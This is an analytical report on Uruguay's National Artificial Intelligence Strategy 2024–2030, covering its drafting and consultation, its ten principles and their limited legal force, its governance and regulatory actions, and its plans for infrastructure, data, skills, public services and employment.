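# Uruguay's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030

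## Where did the Strategy come from, and who shaped it?

Uruguay's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030 ("the Strategy") is the government's plan for the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) across the country, including in companies, universities and public offices. The 58-page Spanish text, *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024–2030*, combines ethical principles with a long list of actions on regulation, infrastructure, skills, the economy and public services. The Strategy is a policy document, not a law. The government approved it in November 2024, a few months before a new president took office.

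Uruguay has about 3.5 million inhabitants and an unusually digital state. The Strategy reports that 91% of households have internet access and that the country ranks first in Latin America, and 25th of 193 countries, in the United Nations' 2024 index of digital government. A regional index of AI development ranks it third, behind Brazil and Chile. The Strategy also acknowledges a weakness, which is that computing infrastructure is expensive and Uruguay's economy and national budget are small.

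AGESIC, the agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society, led the drafting. It is part of the Presidency of the Republic and is responsible for digital-government policy. It also works on cybersecurity. According to a United Nations Development Programme study of the agency (UNDP, 2025), the national incident-response centre, CERTuy, detected and dealt with more than 14,000 incidents in 2024.

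### The 2020 strategy and Article 74

AGESIC had already written the AI Strategy for Digital Government ("the 2020 strategy"), which covered only public administration. AGESIC said its purpose was for public bodies to use AI in developing public services and improving their internal processes. The 2020 strategy had nine principles: purpose, general interest, respect for human rights, transparency, responsibility, ethics, added value, privacy by design, and security. Its four pillars were the governance of AI in public administration, the development of capabilities, the use and application of AI, and digital citizenship.

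Some sources date this earlier strategy to 2019, probably because of when it was drafted. At a meeting with invited experts, recorded in AGESIC's *Mesa de referentes calificados* (2023), Maximiliano Maneiro, deputy head of the agency's technology division, said the drafting took place in late 2018 and early 2019. The version released for public comment, AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020), is dated 2020, and the Strategy also gives that year for the earlier strategy's approval.

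Javier Barreiro, who had promoted the 2020 strategy as AGESIC's head of technology and had since moved to the private sector, told the same experts' meeting that his team had considered a wider scope for it. They decided against it because AGESIC's powers were limited and the task was complex. He thought that a new strategy should go beyond digital government, but that someone would first have to check what AGESIC had the legal authority to do. He also named governance as the unfinished part of the earlier plan.

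Article 74 of Law 20.212, of 6 November 2023, made AGESIC responsible for designing and developing a national AI strategy for the public and private sectors, based on international standards. The strategy had to be consistent with a National Data Strategy, which AGESIC drew up at the same time. Under the same article, AGESIC created the Strategic Committee, a public-sector body for AI and data, and sent parliament recommendations on regulation in June 2024.

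AGESIC had begun revising the 2020 strategy in June 2023, five months before Article 74 of the law gave that work a national mandate. Most of the meetings described below took place before the mandate.

The Strategy describes itself as continuing and seeking to deepen the progress made in the public sector since the 2020 strategy. It contains no clause repealing the earlier document, and AGESIC's web page *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos* lists both strategies without mentioning a repeal. These two official sources therefore don't support saying that the 2020 strategy was replaced.

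### Five stages, most of them before the public consultation

AGESIC organised the work in five stages, following the participation standards of the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments and civil-society groups agree on plans for more open government. UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, gave technical support.

Work on the Strategy began with a diagnosis. Uruguay signed up to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2023 and applied the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a UNESCO tool for testing how prepared a country is to put that recommendation into practice. CAF contributed a second tool, for analysing whether a country's institutions can govern, carry out and sustain an AI policy, and the team compared practice elsewhere. UNESCO published the final RAM report on Uruguay only in October 2024, the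 month the public consultation closed, so people commenting on the draft Strategy had little time to compare the two. The Strategy mentions the assessment but does not set out its findings, so readers cannot see which of the gaps it identified led to which actions.

In the second stage, AGESIC collected proposals at "dialogue tables" (*mesas de diálogo*), round-table meetings with people from one or more sectors, and in discussion groups with children and adolescents. The Strategy counts seven tables, as do AGESIC's slides on the process, which also list three focus groups. However, the agency's published reports cover eight meetings. Perhaps the session with universities was not counted as a table because it was an item added to a meeting on Uruguay's general digital agenda.

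Seven of the eight consultation meetings took place between 28 June and 5 October 2023, before the formal comment period in 2024. The eighth, with the creative industries, was held on 14 May 2024.

In the third stage, the proposals became a first draft. AGESIC and the institutions that would help carry them out assessed together what was feasible. This gave public bodies a second chance to influence the text before anyone else had seen it.

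The fourth stage was a public consultation, held on the government's online participation platform from 16 September to 21 October 2024. AGESIC received 28 proposals from 17 respondents: four civil-society organisations, six private-sector organisations, one multilateral body and six individuals. It divided the proposals into 78 contributions and adopted 63% of them, about 49, in whole or in part. Some of the others were to go into the Roadmap, a later document with deadlines and responsible institutions. The fifth stage was approval and publication.

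### What people asked for, and what became of it

The reports from the tables are detailed enough to compare with the final text. The comparison shows whose concerns were included and in what form. A match between a request and an action does not prove that the request led to the action, because several groups often wanted the same thing and the drafters were also working from international models.

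The general table, the broadest of the meetings, brought together ministries, state companies, universities, firms and civil-society groups on 28 June and 6 July 2023. Many of the comments in AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023) are criticisms of the 2020 strategy as a plan. Ana Tuduri, of the civil-society organisation Data Uruguay, wanted quantifiable goals, a responsible party for every measure, openness about funding and a policy that would not change with each government. Adrián Rosso, of INEFOP, the national institute for employment and vocational training, found the 2020 strategy too general and asked for specific targets and priority sectors. María Inés Fariello, of the Universidad de la República, also asked for funding and for responsible parties to be named.

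The final Strategy falls short of the more concrete plan that people had asked for. It promises monitoring, six-monthly progress reports and a mid-term review, but it leaves deadlines, owners and targets to the Roadmap and attaches no budget to the actions.

Public officials had more success with a request for shared AI tools. At a meeting of the state's AI community on 22 August 2023, one group proposed a platform of AI solutions open to all public bodies. Another group supported the idea because several bodies might be buying the same platform, or hiring suppliers for the same function, without knowing it. AGESIC's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023) records both contributions, and action 2.1.b of the Strategy commits the state to a centralised AI infrastructure accessible to every public body. Officials at the meeting also wanted a regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one.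 The Strategy does not choose a regulator, and it leaves the institutional design for later.

Technology companies talked a lot about funding. AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo Sector privado TI* (2023) records a meeting on 3 October 2023 at which Adolfo Vacarezza of the software firm IWTG complained that no real project can be done with 50,000 dollars and suggested funding fewer, larger ones. The Strategy promises incentives for business but gives no amounts. Some companies also argued that they should be subject to public control. Vacarezza thought the state could not rely on the goodwill of private firms, and his colleague Daniel Carbajal said companies handling sensitive information should be willing to accept audits, for example by the government. Action 1.2.i of the Strategy provides for audit models in both the public and private sectors.

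Businesses also asked for room to experiment. Ivanna Rocha, of the digital-economy chamber CEDU, proposed testing the effects of regulation on start-ups in controlled settings. Two days later, a group of entrepreneurs asked for rules that would allow experiments and help Uruguay stand out, as the tags that trace its cattle help its beef stand out abroad. Action 1.2.l supports regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. But the Strategy ties that action to Article 75 of the same law of November 2023, so parliament had already provided for such experiments.

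The same entrepreneurs wanted more flexible public purchasing, complaining in AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo* (2023) that rigid specifications shut out innovative projects. Action 1.2.g calls for a purchasing policy for AI, with changes to the rules where needed, but it emphasizes ethical, responsible and safe use rather than flexibility.

The final text does not include a seal for ethical AI, although the idea was popular. Barreiro had suggested to the experts a quality seal for careful handling of data and ethical use of AI, which would set Uruguay apart from other countries, just as quality standards help its call centres compete in Europe. On 5 September 2023 Vera Babat, of the company Abstracta, proposed a national seal for ethical and responsible AI at a table organised with Mujeres IT, a collective of women in information technology. Others at her table supported it, and AGESIC's *Mesa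 de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023) lists the seal first among the group's lines of action. Juan Pablo Pignataro, of the state telecommunications company ANTEL, liked the idea but warned that compliance with a seal should not hold back innovation. It is unclear whether this concern led to the seal's omission.

The women's table also insisted that people should be able to deal with a human being when a service becomes automated. Action 3.4.a is weaker. Under it, public bodies should offer alternative service channels so that everyone keeps access, but those channels are not required to be staffed by a person.

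The universities' main problem was training and retaining talent. AGESIC's *Mesa de referentes de la Academia* (2023) records what participants reported on 31 August 2023: the Universidad de la República's engineering faculty enrols about 1,200 students and loses 60% of them in the first semester, and trained researchers then leave the country. Participants asked for public support to give universities the basic capacity to produce talent. Action 2.4.c uses similar wording, offering tools and incentives to strengthen universities' ability to generate and retain AI talent. Participants also suggested a National AI Centre run as a research partnership with industry, but the Strategy reduced this to an action that encourages multidisciplinary research centres in general.

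Artists, publishers and their associations had the most at stake in existing law. They disagreed among themselves, and some doubted that AI could be regulated at all. Maxi Suárez, of the authors' association AGADU, wanted creators to decide whether an AI system could use their work, and several groups called for a review of copyright. The more ambitious proposals in AGESIC's *Ágora de las industrias creativas* (2024) included a tax on companies that use AI, to pay for retraining affected workers, and a single national agency for intellectual property. The Strategy includes neither. On copyright, action 1.2.b calls only for a study of the gaps in intellectual property and civil liability rules, followed by new rules based on national consensus, which is a slow process for creators who wanted protection soon.

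### Many voices, few readers of the draft

According to the Strategy, more than 300 people took part in the tables, from over 40 state institutions, 11 civil-society organisations, 45 private-sector organisations, universities and other groups. Participation was broad, but the totals are uncertain. The participant list at the end of the document has 20 civil-society names and 38 from the private sector, and it omits companies that appear in the report of the women's table, such as Globant. Some people also took part more than once, including Pignataro, who sat at three tables, and it is not clear whether the figure of 300 counts them once or each time.

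Five of the eleven experts at the meeting of 30 June 2023 worked for AGESIC. One of the five, Gonzalo Sosa, was both the agency's legal secretary and the director of the data protection authority, the URCDP. Such overlap is natural enough in a small country with few specialists, but it meant the agency was partly consulting its own staff.

A more serious gap is that the list of participants includes neither the Ministry of Labour nor any trade union, even though nearly every table discussed job losses and retraining and the Strategy has a line of actions on employment. The list is incomplete, and INEFOP did take part, so the ministry and the unions may still have had a say. But their absence from the list suggests that employers and technologists did most of the talking about employment.

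Over 300 people took part in the tables, but only 17 respondents took part in the written consultation. AGESIC or a partner invited people to the tables, whereas a written response takes time and some confidence with policy documents. Many of those who had spoken in 2023 may also have felt that they had made their point. People at the tables discussed themes or the 2020 strategy and could not comment on the new draft, which did not yet exist. The 28 written proposals are the only documented scrutiny of that draft from outside the state, and no university is among the organisations that sent them. The 63% adoption rate shows that AGESIC was willing to change the text, but it includes partial acceptance, and the Strategy does not list which contributions were accepted fully and which partially.

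### Approval and the shape of the document

The Strategic Committee approved the Strategy in November 2024. AGESIC cannot have finished the wording before then, because the text mentions a regional digital agenda that governments approved in Santiago de Chile that month. Uruguay also held its presidential runoff in November, but the published text doesn't give the day of approval, so it is unclear which came first. Either way, an outgoing administration adopted the Strategy, and its successor would have to carry it out for almost all of the period it covers. Tuduri had asked for a policy that would survive a change of government, and the government changed in March 2025, when Yamandú Orsi succeeded Luis Lacalle Pou as president.

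The document that the new government inherited opens with the country's background and a general objective, then sets out ten guiding principles. The rest is a programme organised under three axes: governance, capabilities for AI, and sustainable development. These divide into twelve lines of work (three, four and five respectively), each with its own lettered actions. There are 70 actions in all, with 20 under governance, 18 under capabilities and 32 under sustainable development.

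## What principles and rules does the Strategy set for AI?

The Strategy's ten guiding principles apply to both the public and the private sector. Article 74 of Law 20.212 required the Strategy to be based on equity, non-discrimination, responsibility, accountability, transparency, auditing and safe innovation, with respect for human dignity, the democratic system and the republican form of government. It also made the principles of the country's data protection law part of the Strategy. AGESIC added well-being and sustainable development, the reliability and security of systems, and the participation of many groups in governing AI. It also made auditing, which the law lists separately, part of the principle on accountability.

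Much of the content comes from international texts. The principles draw on two non-binding recommendations, UNESCO's on the ethics of AI and another on AI by the Council of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Uruguay adhered to the OECD recommendation in 2024. The Strategy also takes up what it calls emerging standards from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on the subject. Uruguay followed the drafting as an observer, and the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, two months before the Strategy was approved. The Strategy also draws on a United Nations General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which more than 120 states, including Uruguay, supported.

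### The ten principles

Three of the principles set general aims. Decisions about AI should centre on people's well-being, innovation should be responsible and safe, and the state, companies, universities, technical specialists and civil society should all help govern AI. These principles contain few concrete tasks, though the state should keep assessing AI's social, economic and environmental effects, and developers should build in security and privacy from the design stage and adjust their products in response to feedback.

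The principle on democracy is mostly about public debate. Public bodies should use AI to be more transparent and easier to take part in, and they should counter disinformation without restricting free expression. The Strategy combines digital literacy with legislation, co-regulation and, where suitable, self-regulation by companies. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and when AI has generated or altered what they see. They should also be able to find out how algorithms on online platforms moderate and select content.

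The longest principle, on dignity and human rights, treats public bodies and companies differently because the state has a legal duty to respect, guarantee and protect human rights. Public bodies must therefore avoid uses of AI that could violate those rights and, within their own fields, protect people against violations by private firms. To do this, the state needs procedures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate harm, either before a system goes into use or repeatedly during its life. The level of scrutiny should depend on the system's context and intended use, and on how serious and likely the harm is. A chatbot that gives an office's opening hours would need much less scrutiny than a system that influences who receives medical treatment. If a system violates someone's rights, that person must be able to obtain redress, whether the system belongs to the state or to a company.

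For companies, the Strategy relies on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company has a responsibility to respect human rights in addition to obeying the law. It should avoid infringing rights, use due diligence to find and address its effects on them, and remedy any violations it has committed. The principles are not legally binding, so a company that skips due diligence breaks no law unless another rule requires it.

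The Strategy says that a person should always supervise the results when AI makes or supports a decision, and that someone should check their reliability before acting on them. It says the form of supervision matters most for "high-risk systems", but it doesn't define high risk or specify whether the supervisor must have the time and authority to overrule the system. The principle on equity also warns of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on an algorithm even when it is wrong. This bias could make supervision ineffective if officials approve every output.

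Equity also covers bias in data and models. Developers and users should consider at every stage how a system affects children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups, and should avoid reproducing stereotypes about gender, ethnicity or social condition. Public bodies should also open up public data so that training data better represents groups it usually leaves out.

The Strategy's rules on personal data draw on existing law. Public bodies and companies must protect privacy from the design stage onwards and follow the guidelines of the URCDP, the data protection authority. Examples include registering databases, reporting security breaches, carrying out impact assessments and appointing data protection officers.

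The Strategy pairs transparency with explainability. Organisations should disclose when they use AI, make results clear enough for those affected to challenge them, and make AI-generated content identifiable where technically feasible and appropriate. A Government of Uruguay guide to algorithmic transparency links transparency to access to information about how a system operates, and explainability to whether people can understand that information. For example, a ministry that published only its source code would be transparent but would explain little to most applicants. The Strategy also allows limits on disclosure, because organisations must balance it against other rights.

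Under the accountability principle, organisations are responsible for ensuring that their systems work correctly and for following all the other principles. They should decide who is responsible for what, keep their datasets traceable and make their systems auditable. The principle on reliability and security calls for systems that give consistent results and recover from failures and attacks, and it incorporates Uruguay's existing cybersecurity rules.

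### What is binding

The principles use the word "must" throughout, but under a clause at the start of the chapter, they create no legal obligations beyond those in existing law. They only specify the minimum measures and practices for meeting those obligations. The OECD's policy database, in its entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), overstates the document's legal force by saying it "sets rules for how AI should be developed and used". No authority can fine a company merely for ignoring a principle, and someone with a grievance would have to rely on a statute, a human rights treaty or the constitution.

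Data protection is binding because it was already law. The Government of Uruguay's *Ley de Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2008), or Law 18.331, applies to both public bodies and companies. Its Articles 5 to 12 set out the principles of legality, accuracy, purpose limitation, prior informed consent, security, confidentiality and proactive responsibility. Parliament wrote these principles into the Strategy through Article 74.

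Article 16 of the same law comes closest to a rule on AI, although its current wording dates from 2010. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects and significantly affects them, if the decision rests on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, such as work performance, credit, reliability or conduct. People can also challenge an official or private decision that assesses their behaviour when such processing is its only basis, and the organisation must then disclose the criteria and the program it used. The phrase "only basis" (*único fundamento*) weakens this protection, because an organisation can reply that a person made the final decision.

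The URCDP could presumably narrow that loophole by defining how much human involvement is enough. In October 2022 parliament gave it the power to set the criteria and procedures that organisations must follow in automated processing under Article 16.

The other main statute, Law 18.381 of 2008, gives people access to public information. The Strategy reminds public bodies that they must comply with this law when they use AI to deliver services or support decisions. The law does not cover ordinary companies, so someone turned down by a bank's algorithm has to rely on Law 18.331.

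### An example: sorting benefit applications

Suppose a ministry uses AI to sort applications for a family benefit. The system compares each application with other state records and gives it a score. Applications with high scores go to an official for quick approval. The rest go into a slower queue, and the system proposes refusing some of them.

The ministry would not normally need the applicants' consent, because Article 9 of Law 18.331 exempts data that the state collects to carry out its functions, but other duties would still apply.

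| Stage | What existing law requires | What the Strategy recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build in privacy, with a data protection impact assessment where the regulations call for one (Law 18.331, Article 12) | Assess the effects on all human rights, in proportion to the risk |
| Collecting and combining data | Tell applicants the purpose, the recipients and the consequences of not answering (Article 13); collect no excessive data (Article 7); share data between databases only under a law or with consent (Article 8) | Tell applicants that the ministry uses AI; check the data for bias |
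| Refusal | Allow a challenge and disclose the criteria and program, if automated assessment was the only basis (Article 16) | Have a person supervise the results; give reasons that applicants can understand and contest |
| Errors in the data | Give applicants access to their data, and correct mistakes or justify not doing so, within five working days (Articles 14 and 15) | Keep datasets traceable |
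| Public scrutiny | Answer requests for information, subject to the exceptions in Law 18.381 | Make the system auditable; use open AI models |

The ministry would also need the URCDP's permission to send the data to a country without adequate protection. OPP, the government's planning and budget office, lists authorising such transfers among the URCDP's tasks. This requirement could matter a good deal because many AI services run on servers abroad.

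An applicant placed in the slow queue may struggle to show that there has been a decision with legal effects, because the ministry has refused nothing, even though the family may wait months for money. If an official signs a refusal that the system proposed, the ministry can argue that the score was not the only basis for it. It is also debatable whether working out someone's eligibility from their income evaluates their "personality". A score for the likelihood of fraud fits Article 16 better, because the article lists reliability and conduct as examples. Under the Strategy's principles, all these applicants should have human supervision and an explanation, but it is much less certain that they could insist on either in court.

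### Institutions

The government would turn principles into rules through the governance axis. Of its 20 actions, three concern institutions, twelve regulation and five international work.

Action 1.1.a calls for a national governance model, with permanent channels for participation and arrangements for monitoring and accountability. The model is still to be defined. Action 1.1.b would expand or adjust the powers of public bodies so that they can supervise AI and handle complaints. This suggests that existing bodies would share supervision, perhaps with a health authority overseeing medical AI and a financial one overseeing credit scoring, although the wording doesn't rule out a new regulator. Action 1.1.c would develop the Observatory, a public source of information on AI in Uruguayan public bodies, into a resource centre for all sectors.

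The Strategic Committee, which approved the Strategy, is a limited substitute for such a model. The Strategy does not list the committee's members, but AGESIC publishes the minutes of its meetings. A committee for the public sector alone fits poorly with the tenth principle, under which many groups should take part in governance. Article 74 allows AGESIC to set up working groups, advisory committees and other forms of participation that include companies, universities and organised civil society, but it gives none of them the power to issue binding rules.

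AGESIC's own powers over AI are also weak. Article 74 lets it make recommendations to public bodies and companies, including on the supervision of compliance. The same law is much stricter on cybersecurity. Public bodies, and private ones in critical sectors, must adopt effective security measures, appoint someone responsible for information security and report incidents within 24 hours. AGESIC can issue formal warnings and order them to comply, and every six months it sends parliament a list of those that have not complied. Parliament was therefore willing to impose digital obligations in 2023, but it imposed none for AI.

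The independence of AI supervision is also unsettled. The URCDP has technical autonomy, but both it and the authority for access to public information are part of AGESIC. If they become the main supervisors of AI, they will be checking systems that AGESIC promotes and sometimes builds.

### Regulation

Under Action 1.2.a, the government would first look for gaps in existing law. It would then promote binding or voluntary instruments, based mainly on risk and adapted to the different layers of the technology and the different roles in a system's life cycle. For example, a company that trains a model would have different duties from a ministry that buys it. Action 1.2.d adds rules for specific sectors, such as health, education, insurance and finance, the creative industries, the environment and neurotechnology.

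Under action 1.2.a, the country would also decide by national consensus which uses of AI are unacceptable because of their effect on people's rights, and would consider bans or moratoria on them. The Strategy gives no example of such a use, so a company planning a product can't tell from it which uses might be banned.

This vagueness matters most for police use of AI. Action 1.2.c calls only for seeking to balance innovation in public security with civil and political rights. Under Article 3, Law 18.331 does not cover databases whose purpose is public security, defence or the investigation of crime, so a person whom police software wrongly flags as a suspect may be unable to use Article 16, the main existing protection against automated judgements. The constitution and human rights treaties still apply, but they contain no detailed rules on uses such as facial recognition.

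Action 1.2.f calls for addressing disinformation through a "holistic and systemic" approach that respects free expression, but it doesn't name any measures. The Strategy leaves civil liability, like copyright, to the study of legal gaps under action 1.2.b. Until then, a family wrongly refused a benefit might not know whether to seek compensation from the ministry or its software supplier.

Public procurement offers a quicker route, because the state can set conditions for its suppliers without first regulating the whole market. Law 20.212 already requires AGESIC and the state purchasing agency to include security requirements in tender documents and list the products that need a security report before purchase. The AI purchasing policy in action 1.2.g could similarly include impact assessments and rights of inspection. Compulsory audits will take longer, because action 1.2.i provides for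 them in cases that regulation must first define.

The international actions are more routine and include specialised training for Uruguay's representatives, access to cooperation funds, and support for companies, academics and civil-society groups that help set technical standards. The support for standards work may matter more than it appears to, since a small market will mostly use systems built to standards that others have written.

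### Sandboxes under Article 75

Regulatory sandboxes have the firmest legal basis of any measure in the governance axis. Article 75 of Law 20.212 requires AGESIC to promote these controlled environments for testing innovative technology. A proposal must describe how the trial will be supervised, how long it will last, which rules it affects and what exceptions it needs. It must also include a data protection impact assessment and a plan for dealing with any damage. The proposal then goes to a technical committee made up of AGESIC, the URCDP and every public body with authority over the subject. AGESIC can approve the trial only if the committee's report is favourable.

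Parliament gave AGESIC 90 days from the law's promulgation, until early February 2024, to draft the detailed regulations. The implementing decree (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025) is dated 2 December 2025 and bars any exception that would violate a statute or the constitution. This important safeguard means a sandbox can relax lesser regulations but cannot suspend people's rights under Law 18.331.

### Should the hard choices have waited?

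Before the Strategy was finished, Parliament had asked for advice on legislation. Article 74 gave AGESIC 180 days to submit its recommendations. AGESIC prepared the June 2024 report with other public bodies, and academics and civil society contributed. According to the Strategy, the recommendations covered three subjects: institutions and governance; ethics, human rights and democracy; and responsible innovation.

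All three subjects reappear in the governance axis. The actions on institutions address the first, those on risk assessment, police use and disinformation address rights and democracy, and the sandboxes address innovation. But the report was meant for parliament, which can legislate, while the Strategy mostly commits the executive to studies and consultation. The first regulatory action was still to identify gaps in the law, five months after AGESIC sent its recommendations. The Strategy mentions the report among the milestones of 2024, but its actions do not build on it.

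Pablo da Rocha, writing about Uruguay's general debate on AI in *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), a column for the newspaper la diaria, argued that this order should be reversed. If a country adopts the technology first and discusses limits later, he wrote, AI will already be part of how people work and will have created dependencies that are hard to reverse. He proposed a framework law that sets out responsibilities, procedures, rights and prohibitions, together with guides for individual sectors. The framework would combine Japan's flexible institutions with a compulsory minimum of rights on the European model, and would apply to those who develop, sell, buy and use AI systems. The Strategy has the sectoral part of this plan but lacks the compulsory minimum, and its other two axes encourage adoption in the meantime.

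There is a reasonable case for seeking consensus first. AGESIC could not have banned anything through a policy document, because a general prohibition on companies needs an act of parliament. Opinions were also divided, most obviously between artists who wanted control over their work and companies that wanted room to experiment. Rules without broad support might not have outlasted the change of government. Trials can also show what burdens a rule would impose before it applies to everyone, which is why Ivanna Rocha proposed controlled tests.

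This defence is convincing for bans, copyright and liability, but less so where the state already had the power to act. The URCDP could have set criteria for automated decisions at any time after October 2022, yet none of the 20 governance actions directs it to do so. Public bodies could also have begun writing safeguards into their own contracts.

Consensus also depends on who takes part in the debate. The Cuesta Duarte Institute, the research institute of the trade-union federation PIT-CNT, referred to AGESIC's strategy when it introduced Raso Delgue's *Los desafíos de las relaciones laborales ante la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on AI and labour relations. More than a year after the Strategy's approval, it wrote that the debate on regulation still needed to include workers and their organisations.

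## What does the Strategy plan for skills, the economy and public services?

Besides its governance axis, the Strategy has two axes for putting AI to use, which together contain 50 actions. The capabilities axis covers the computers, data, security and trained people the country would need first. The sustainable development axis covers how companies, researchers, schools and public offices would then use them.

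### The starting point in 2024

The main computing resource listed in the Strategy is ClusterUY, a national supercomputing centre that opened in 2018 and supports research. It had more than 2,240 cores in ordinary processors (CPUs) and 100,352 in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A single graphics card contains thousands of cores, so the GPU total would match 28 of Nvidia's P100 cards, a 2016 model with 3,584 cores. Companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of much newer cards.

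Schools were in a stronger position. Ceibal, the state's centre for digital technology in education, has offered computational thinking in the last three grades of public primary school since 2017. In 2022 it added projects on how AI works and what its limits are, and by 2024 the programme reached 74% of pupils in those grades. Six universities also offered degrees or diplomas in AI or data science.

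Uruguay's IT companies already sold 1,816 million dollars' worth of software abroad in 2022, mostly to the United States. This was 65% of their turnover. The Strategy also gives a figure of 1,172 million for 2023, but it comes from a different organisation, so the lower number doesn't mean that exports fell. Uruguay XXI, the state agency that promotes exports and investment, later put the turnover of the industry chamber's members at 3,681 million dollars in 2024, equivalent to 4.5% of GDP. Almost 500 million of that came from data services sold by the state company ANTEL.

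### Computing power and data

Action 2.1.a calls for a national plan for advanced digital infrastructure, and action 2.1.b would give public bodies a shared, central set of AI platforms and tools. Uruguay cannot build everything itself, so action 2.1.d seeks agreements to give its researchers and companies access to high-performance computing centres abroad. This works well for training a model, which takes a lot of computing power for a limited time. It is less suitable for a hospital or tax office, which would have to send sensitive data abroad every day.

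The capabilities axis also covers data. A system trained mostly on foreign material may contain little information about Uruguayan institutions or ways of speaking, so under action 2.2.a the state would produce training data that reflects the country's culture, political organisation and social diversity. Other actions support open-data platforms, safe access to private companies' data, and "data spaces" for strategic sectors, where organisations share data under common rules.

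Much of the practical work depends on the companion document on data, Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030* ("the Data Strategy"). Suppose the health ministry wants to train a system that predicts demand for hospital beds. Its staff would first have to find out who holds the relevant records, and the Data Strategy provides for a single public catalogue of the data the state manages. Hospitals may record the same illness in different ways, which a national interoperability plan is meant to fix. The ministry would also need permission to combine the records, on terms set by the rules and licences of a data space, within data protection law. It could store and analyse them on a central, secure data infrastructure. Where real records are too sensitive to share, researchers could use synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones.

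Uruguay already has a platform that connects the computer systems of different public bodies, a law that has required those bodies to exchange information since 2010, and a national open-data catalogue with more than 2,500 datasets. Most of the AI actions on data would build on these. But the Data Strategy also leaves its deadlines and responsible institutions to a later roadmap, so an AI project may have to wait for a data project that has no date either. The Data Strategy also received less outside scrutiny, since its public consultation lasted two weeks and drew only 11 proposals.

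### Security and training

The three cybersecurity actions deal with attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, or might tamper with the data a hospital's AI system learns from. Universities, companies and the state would set up specialised groups to detect these threats early and coordinate a response. They would also write technical guidelines for systems that can withstand attacks, and use them to train professionals in critical sectors.

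Training is meant to start in early childhood education and continue into working life. The first step under Action 2.4.a is to find out what training people need. All job-training courses would include material on how technology is changing work, and the state would continue to encourage women to enrol in technical degrees. The plan for training officials covers every level of the state, including legislators, the justice system and regulators. This matters for the rights described earlier, since a judge hearing a challenge to an automated decision has to understand what the system did.

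For the general public, the Strategy plans courses adapted to different groups and campaigns explaining people's rights when they deal with AI and how to enforce them. The campaigns will be of limited use if those rights are weak. The Strategy also plans to train people who can teach others and to give attention to the particular problems of children, older people and people with disabilities. Adults probably have the most to gain, because Ceibal's programme already reaches most older primary pupils in public schools.

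### Companies, research and public services

Action 3.1.a offers incentives, training and help in testing whether an idea works, mainly to small and medium-sized firms. A separate action promotes open-source AI, which anyone can inspect, adapt and run. Several others favour "digital public goods", meaning open software, data or AI models that others can freely reuse for public benefit. For example, if one ministry paid for a tool that sorts letters from citizens and released it as a digital public good, a local council could adapt it without paying to build it again.

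For researchers, the Strategy proposes multidisciplinary centres, exchanges for master's and doctoral students, joint projects with foreign institutions and more support for women in the field. Start-ups would get specialised incubators. Uruguay already has an interdisciplinary data-science centre, CICADA, which the Universidad de la República launched in 2021 and which has worked on medical images, genomics and language processing. Microsoft's AI laboratory in Montevideo, run with the state's technological laboratory LATU, has helped more than 70 Uruguayan start-ups.

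The state would begin its own adoption of AI with an assessment and a plan. The plan would focus on tasks that many offices share, such as answering the public, managing documents and searching for information. The more ambitious Action 3.4.b would use AI to predict trends, manage resources and monitor public policies in areas such as health, education and employment. These uses can affect people far more than a search tool, but the action contains no extra safeguards, so protection would depend on rules that the governance axis has yet to produce.

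### Jobs

The employment line begins with studies of how AI will affect different sectors and of gaps in labour law, then provides for retraining people in and out of work. Action 3.5.d would bring business chambers and workers' organisations together to identify opportunities and training needs. This gives unions a role, although the list of participants in the drafting does not include them. Other actions encourage new occupations, such as reviewing AI-generated content, and use AI to help people with disabilities find work.

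None of the six actions mentions income support for people who lose their jobs or singles out the software industry. The second omission is surprising, because software development accounts for 80% of the sector's exports and writing code is one of the tasks that AI now does best. Foreign clients might need fewer Uruguayan programmers, or the same programmers might take on larger projects. The planned studies could help show which is happening, but they would be useful only if the government carries them out soon enough to act on the results.

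### How firm are the commitments?

The Strategy acknowledges that investment will be a challenge, but it doesn't give costs, deadlines or responsible institutions for its actions. Of the 50 actions under capabilities and sustainable development, 26 open with a weak verb such as "promote", "encourage", "support" or "strengthen". The capabilities axis is firmer, with 7 such openings among its 18 actions, compared with 19 out of 32 under sustainable development. Some actions also overlap, so the Strategy contains slightly fewer than 70 distinct actions. For example, two call for a training plan for state employees, and the governance and capabilities axes each include one to adapt the cybersecurity framework to AI.

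Action 2.1.b, on shared infrastructure for public bodies, is one of the more concrete commitments because it specifies a product and who should have access to it. It would therefore be easy to see if only some of those bodies had access. A published catalogue of tools, a list of the bodies able to use them, and records of their use would be good evidence that the commitment had been met. A fall in the number of separate contracts for the same function would suggest that the state was also saving money.

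By contrast, action 3.1.b is to promote private investment in AI that contributes to research, innovation and economic growth. The government could arguably fulfil it by holding a single investment conference or offering a tax break that no company used. A fair test would compare private investment in AI with its level in 2024 and look for signs that government action attracted investors. The Strategy provides no figure for that comparison. Google had already chosen Uruguay for a data centre and Microsoft had opened its laboratory, so officials could easily credit the Strategy with spending that would have happened anyway.

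Action 3.4.e creates a system of indicators for AI policy and for public services that use AI. Possible indicators include adoption, efficiency, public satisfaction and new jobs, but they have no targets.

AGESIC's failure to give budget amounts is partly excusable. Uruguayan governments set a five-year budget in their first year in office, and the outgoing administration of November 2024 could not commit its successor's money. This explains less well why the Strategy doesn't name the institution leading each action. The drafting process included an assessment of feasibility with the institutions concerned, so AGESIC could at least have named the leads.

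### The debate over "sovereign AI"

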